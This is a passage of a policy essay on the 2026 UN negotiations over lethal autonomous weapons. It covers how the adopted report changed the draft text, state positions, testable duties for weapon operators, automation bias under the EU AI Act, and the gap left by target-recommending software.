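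On the Friday evening the chair "stopped the clock", which lets diplomats carry on past a deadline, and the group then adopted its report. (AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.) The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting the following week, where delegates discussed the result. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced deletions and other changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The delegates' statements and the new definition together show fairly well what happened to the December draft.

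| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Changed: systems "capable of" this "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Changed: delegates speak of "control and human judgment", which people exercise "directly or indirectly" |
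| Understanding the weapon | Commanders and operators understand its capabilities and limitations | Survived in some form: people must be able to understand its use and expected effects |
| Training, interfaces and automation bias | States "should" act on all three | Probably survived in some form |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | Human intervention needed for significant ones | Fell, by France's account |
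| Legal review after modification | Needed if the change is significant | Fell, by France's account; the United States says the group ran out of time |
| Detail on testing | Includes realistic simulations | Reduced or dropped, by France's account |
| Ethical considerations | Part of the human assessment | Fell, by Panama's account |
| Military objects only | Included | Fell before the final session, according to the ICRC |

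The entry on training, interfaces and automation bias is an inference. Training and automation bias were still in the draft during the final week, and neither France nor Panama mentioned any of the three when describing what the report lacked. It is harder to infer what happened to the limits on time and area and to timely deactivation. Italy said the report still contained measures that put judgement and control into practice, but Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to do this. Neither said which measures it meant.

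The provision on changes to the mission seems to have been dropped in the final hours. That afternoon, Turkey was still stating for the record how it understood a paragraph about mission parameters, according to a United Nations transcript. The provision matters for operators because they can predict what a weapon will do only if it keeps to the mission they know about.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" doesn't limit how indirect the control may be. It reasonably covers a commander who controls a weapon by limiting where it can go, but a state could argue that it also covers an engineer who set the target criteria years earlier.

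### What the new definition covers

Before the group adopted the report, the chair put on record its understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended or how its crew are using it. On that reading, a Patriot battery is probably covered even in semi-automatic mode, because it can also fire without an operator's approval. The crew that shot down the Tornado would then have had a right to the training and interfaces that the text describes, whichever mode they were in.

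The definition appears to exclude weapons that attack a specific group of targets people have picked, such as a particular formation of tanks. It covers a weapon that is given only a category, such as "tanks", and finds targets of that type on its own. The American directive draws a very similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds the new wording unclear about networks. Earlier drafts required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded anything the weapon could work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The adopted text requires only that they be "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, so the combination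 that counts as the weapon can change from one attack to the next. The chair told the group that the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

States also interpreted the language on human control and judgment differently. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and judgment as one of the group's two main advances. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all of the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

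### Two more years

The Review Conference, a meeting of all the convention's parties, took up the report in Geneva in November 2026. Before the conference, Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that a group of seven countries wanted to finish a year sooner.

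The conference agreed on less. It told the expert group to draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028 but put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Drafters will therefore write duties about operators without knowing whether those duties will have legal force. This uncertainty may make states more willing to accept detailed wording, but it also gives opponents of a treaty little reason to hurry.

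| Party | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms; wants more work on how existing law applies and exchanges of national practice |
| Russia | Existing law is enough; each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol to the convention |
| Red Cross | A binding treaty, with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction to objects that are military by nature |

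Russia's position is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments on operators. At the preparatory meeting, Russia accepted that human control matters for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own method. If each state also decides whether its method works, a state could count a four-second window for a veto as control, and other states would have no agreed grounds to object. The United States accepts that the group should discuss specific measures, so it differs from the treaty states more over legal force than over what operators need.

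Support for negotiation is broad but easy to overstate, because the counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts over 70 states that accept the group's text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. Jurist reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one. In October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the United Nations, where no single state can block a resolution. Under the consensus rule, this support could not overcome opposition from the United States and Russia. The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty.

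In the same month, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House had stated in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi wanted humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a text, nobody can tell what "involved" means, and the word also describes everyone discussed so far who approved a computer's proposal.

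### Which duties someone could measure

Pairing each duty with a possible test makes the rules look more useful and their gaps easier to see. Researchers have proposed or used the tests below for interfaces and operators.

| Duty | How testers could check it | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on duration, area, targets and number of attacks | Compare the orders with the weapon's log | How wide the limits may be |
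| Timely deactivation | Change the scene and time how long the weapon takes to turn away | How many seconds count as timely, and whether a person has to be able to do it |
| An understandable interface | Blank the screen and ask operators what was on it | How many answers they have to get right |
| Training in the weapon's limits | Ask operators to predict where it will fail, then compare this with test results | The pass mark, and how soon to test again |
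| Measures against automation bias | Plant errors and count how many operators catch | Which catch rate is good enough |
| "Appropriate" or "context-appropriate" judgement | No test until someone specifies the context | Nearly everything |

So most of the duties could be measured, but neither the directive nor the December draft gives a figure for any of them. An army could therefore say truthfully that it had mitigated automation bias if a new display raised the share of planted errors that operators catch from 10 to 15 per cent, although they would still miss 85 in 100. Whether it had mitigated the bias "as much as possible" would depend on what it could afford.

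One good reason not to put figures in a treaty is that a catch rate suitable for reviewing a parked truck as a target would be unsuitable for missile defence. Another is that a figure that is right for 2026 software may soon be wrong. A more workable rule would require each military to set its own figures for each weapon before it enters service, test real operators against them, and keep the results. The directive's senior reviewers already look at test plans, so the United States could do this without a treaty.

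Other states would struggle to check any of this. The December draft asks for legal reviews, testing and internal investigations, but states exchange information only voluntarily. Few militaries would publish the share of false targets that their operators fail to recognize, since an enemy could use it. This limits what an agreement can achieve, though a military that tests its own operators honestly would still learn something that protects civilians and its own pilots.

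Operators may also understand an interface but fail to use it. The air-warfare adviser on USS Vincennes surely knew how to read the altitude panel, but he never looked at it. A test of "understandable" interfaces would have to include noise, fatigue and competing tasks, much as the directive requires realistic conditions when testing the weapon.

### Awareness as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias but does not say what to do about it. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants. The company that provides the system must enable the people overseeing it "to remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, but it is an example of how to write such a duty. Because of the exemption, European law requires companies to warn recruiters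 about trusting a ranked list of candidates, but does not require a similar warning for officers using a ranked list of targets.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify several weaknesses in the Act. As far as they know, it is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but it names only automation bias and omits the opposite error, algorithm aversion. A company that wants to be safe might therefore design a product that people overrule too often.

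The duty also falls only on the provider, which designs the screen and writes the instructions. The organisation that uses the system contributes to the problem too, because it controls how many cases each person reviews, how tired they get and whether anyone holds them to account. Laux and Ruschemeier think another article can be read as implying a similar duty for users, though the Act doesn't state one. The United Nations draft is better in this respect because it addresses states, which both buy the weapons and set their crews' workload.

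Awareness is also hard to prove, because it is a state of mind. The Act requires oversight to be effective, so Laux and Ruschemeier reject the idea that a provider can create awareness just by putting a paragraph in the manual. But they admit that one bad decision rarely shows that a person was biased, because careful people make mistakes too. An investigator would need many decisions by the same people, and could check the time stamps for signs that nobody was paying attention.

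Investigators also need to know what the right decisions were, and sometimes there is no agreed answer. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring program invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's own fairness standard of 80 per cent, but the employer might still consider the selection fair. Some targeting questions have a correct answer, such as whether a truck was carrying rifles, so testers can plant false cases and count the misses. But a test with planted errors can't show how well an operator judged whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive, because that question doesn't have a correct answer in the same sense.

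The deeper objection is that awareness may not help much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review of the experiments, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. That may be too pessimistic about training in general, but a lecture on bias is a poor substitute for more time, a second source or an interface that makes people decide before they see the advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They consider testing each oversight arrangement the best method, though probably too expensive to require everywhere. The expense is much easier to justify for software that helps choose whom to kill.

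The December draft's wording is stronger than the Act's because "measures to prevent and mitigate" bias can include changes to the screen, the staffing or the pace, although a state could still comply with a slide presentation alone. The directive instead concentrates on teaching people the machine's limits. This is probably more useful to operators than a general warning about bias, because they learn when to distrust the machine.

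### Software that only recommends

None of these duties clearly applies to a program that proposes a target and leaves the attack to a person. The United Nations definition covers only systems that can attack without an operator's intervention, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Software like Maven therefore falls outside both, as would Lavender as the Israeli officers described it. Yet the people using such programs depend on a machine's selection as heavily as anyone in a Patriot control station.

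One argument for this boundary is that the talks concern weapons, and a definition that included every program that helps an analyst would cover maps and databases. Another is that the law of armed conflict applies to an attack whichever software proposed the target. But that law was in force when the school in Minab was hit, and it doesn't specify how old a record may be before someone has to check it again, or how long a reviewer needs.

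Sari's point about networks could narrow the gap. If a program that recommends targets feeds a weapon that can attack by itself, the two may be "operating together" and so count as one autonomous system, even when a person approves each strike. States that dislike this result will probably resist it in the next two years of drafting. This reading would also leave out the simplest arrangement, in which a program lists an address and an officer sends a crewed aircraft to bomb it.

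Drafters could deal with that case without changing the definition of a weapon. The duties on interfaces, training and automation bias concern a person reading a machine's output, so they would apply equally well to software that only recommends. A short provision could extend them to any system that proposes targets for attack. It could also require the display to show when somebody last checked each target against new evidence, and require the military to record how long each review took. The reported understanding between Trump and Xi is the only one of these texts or statements that seems to cover such software, since it concerns military decisions made with AI and not a type of weapon. It also requires the least of the person, who only has to be involved.
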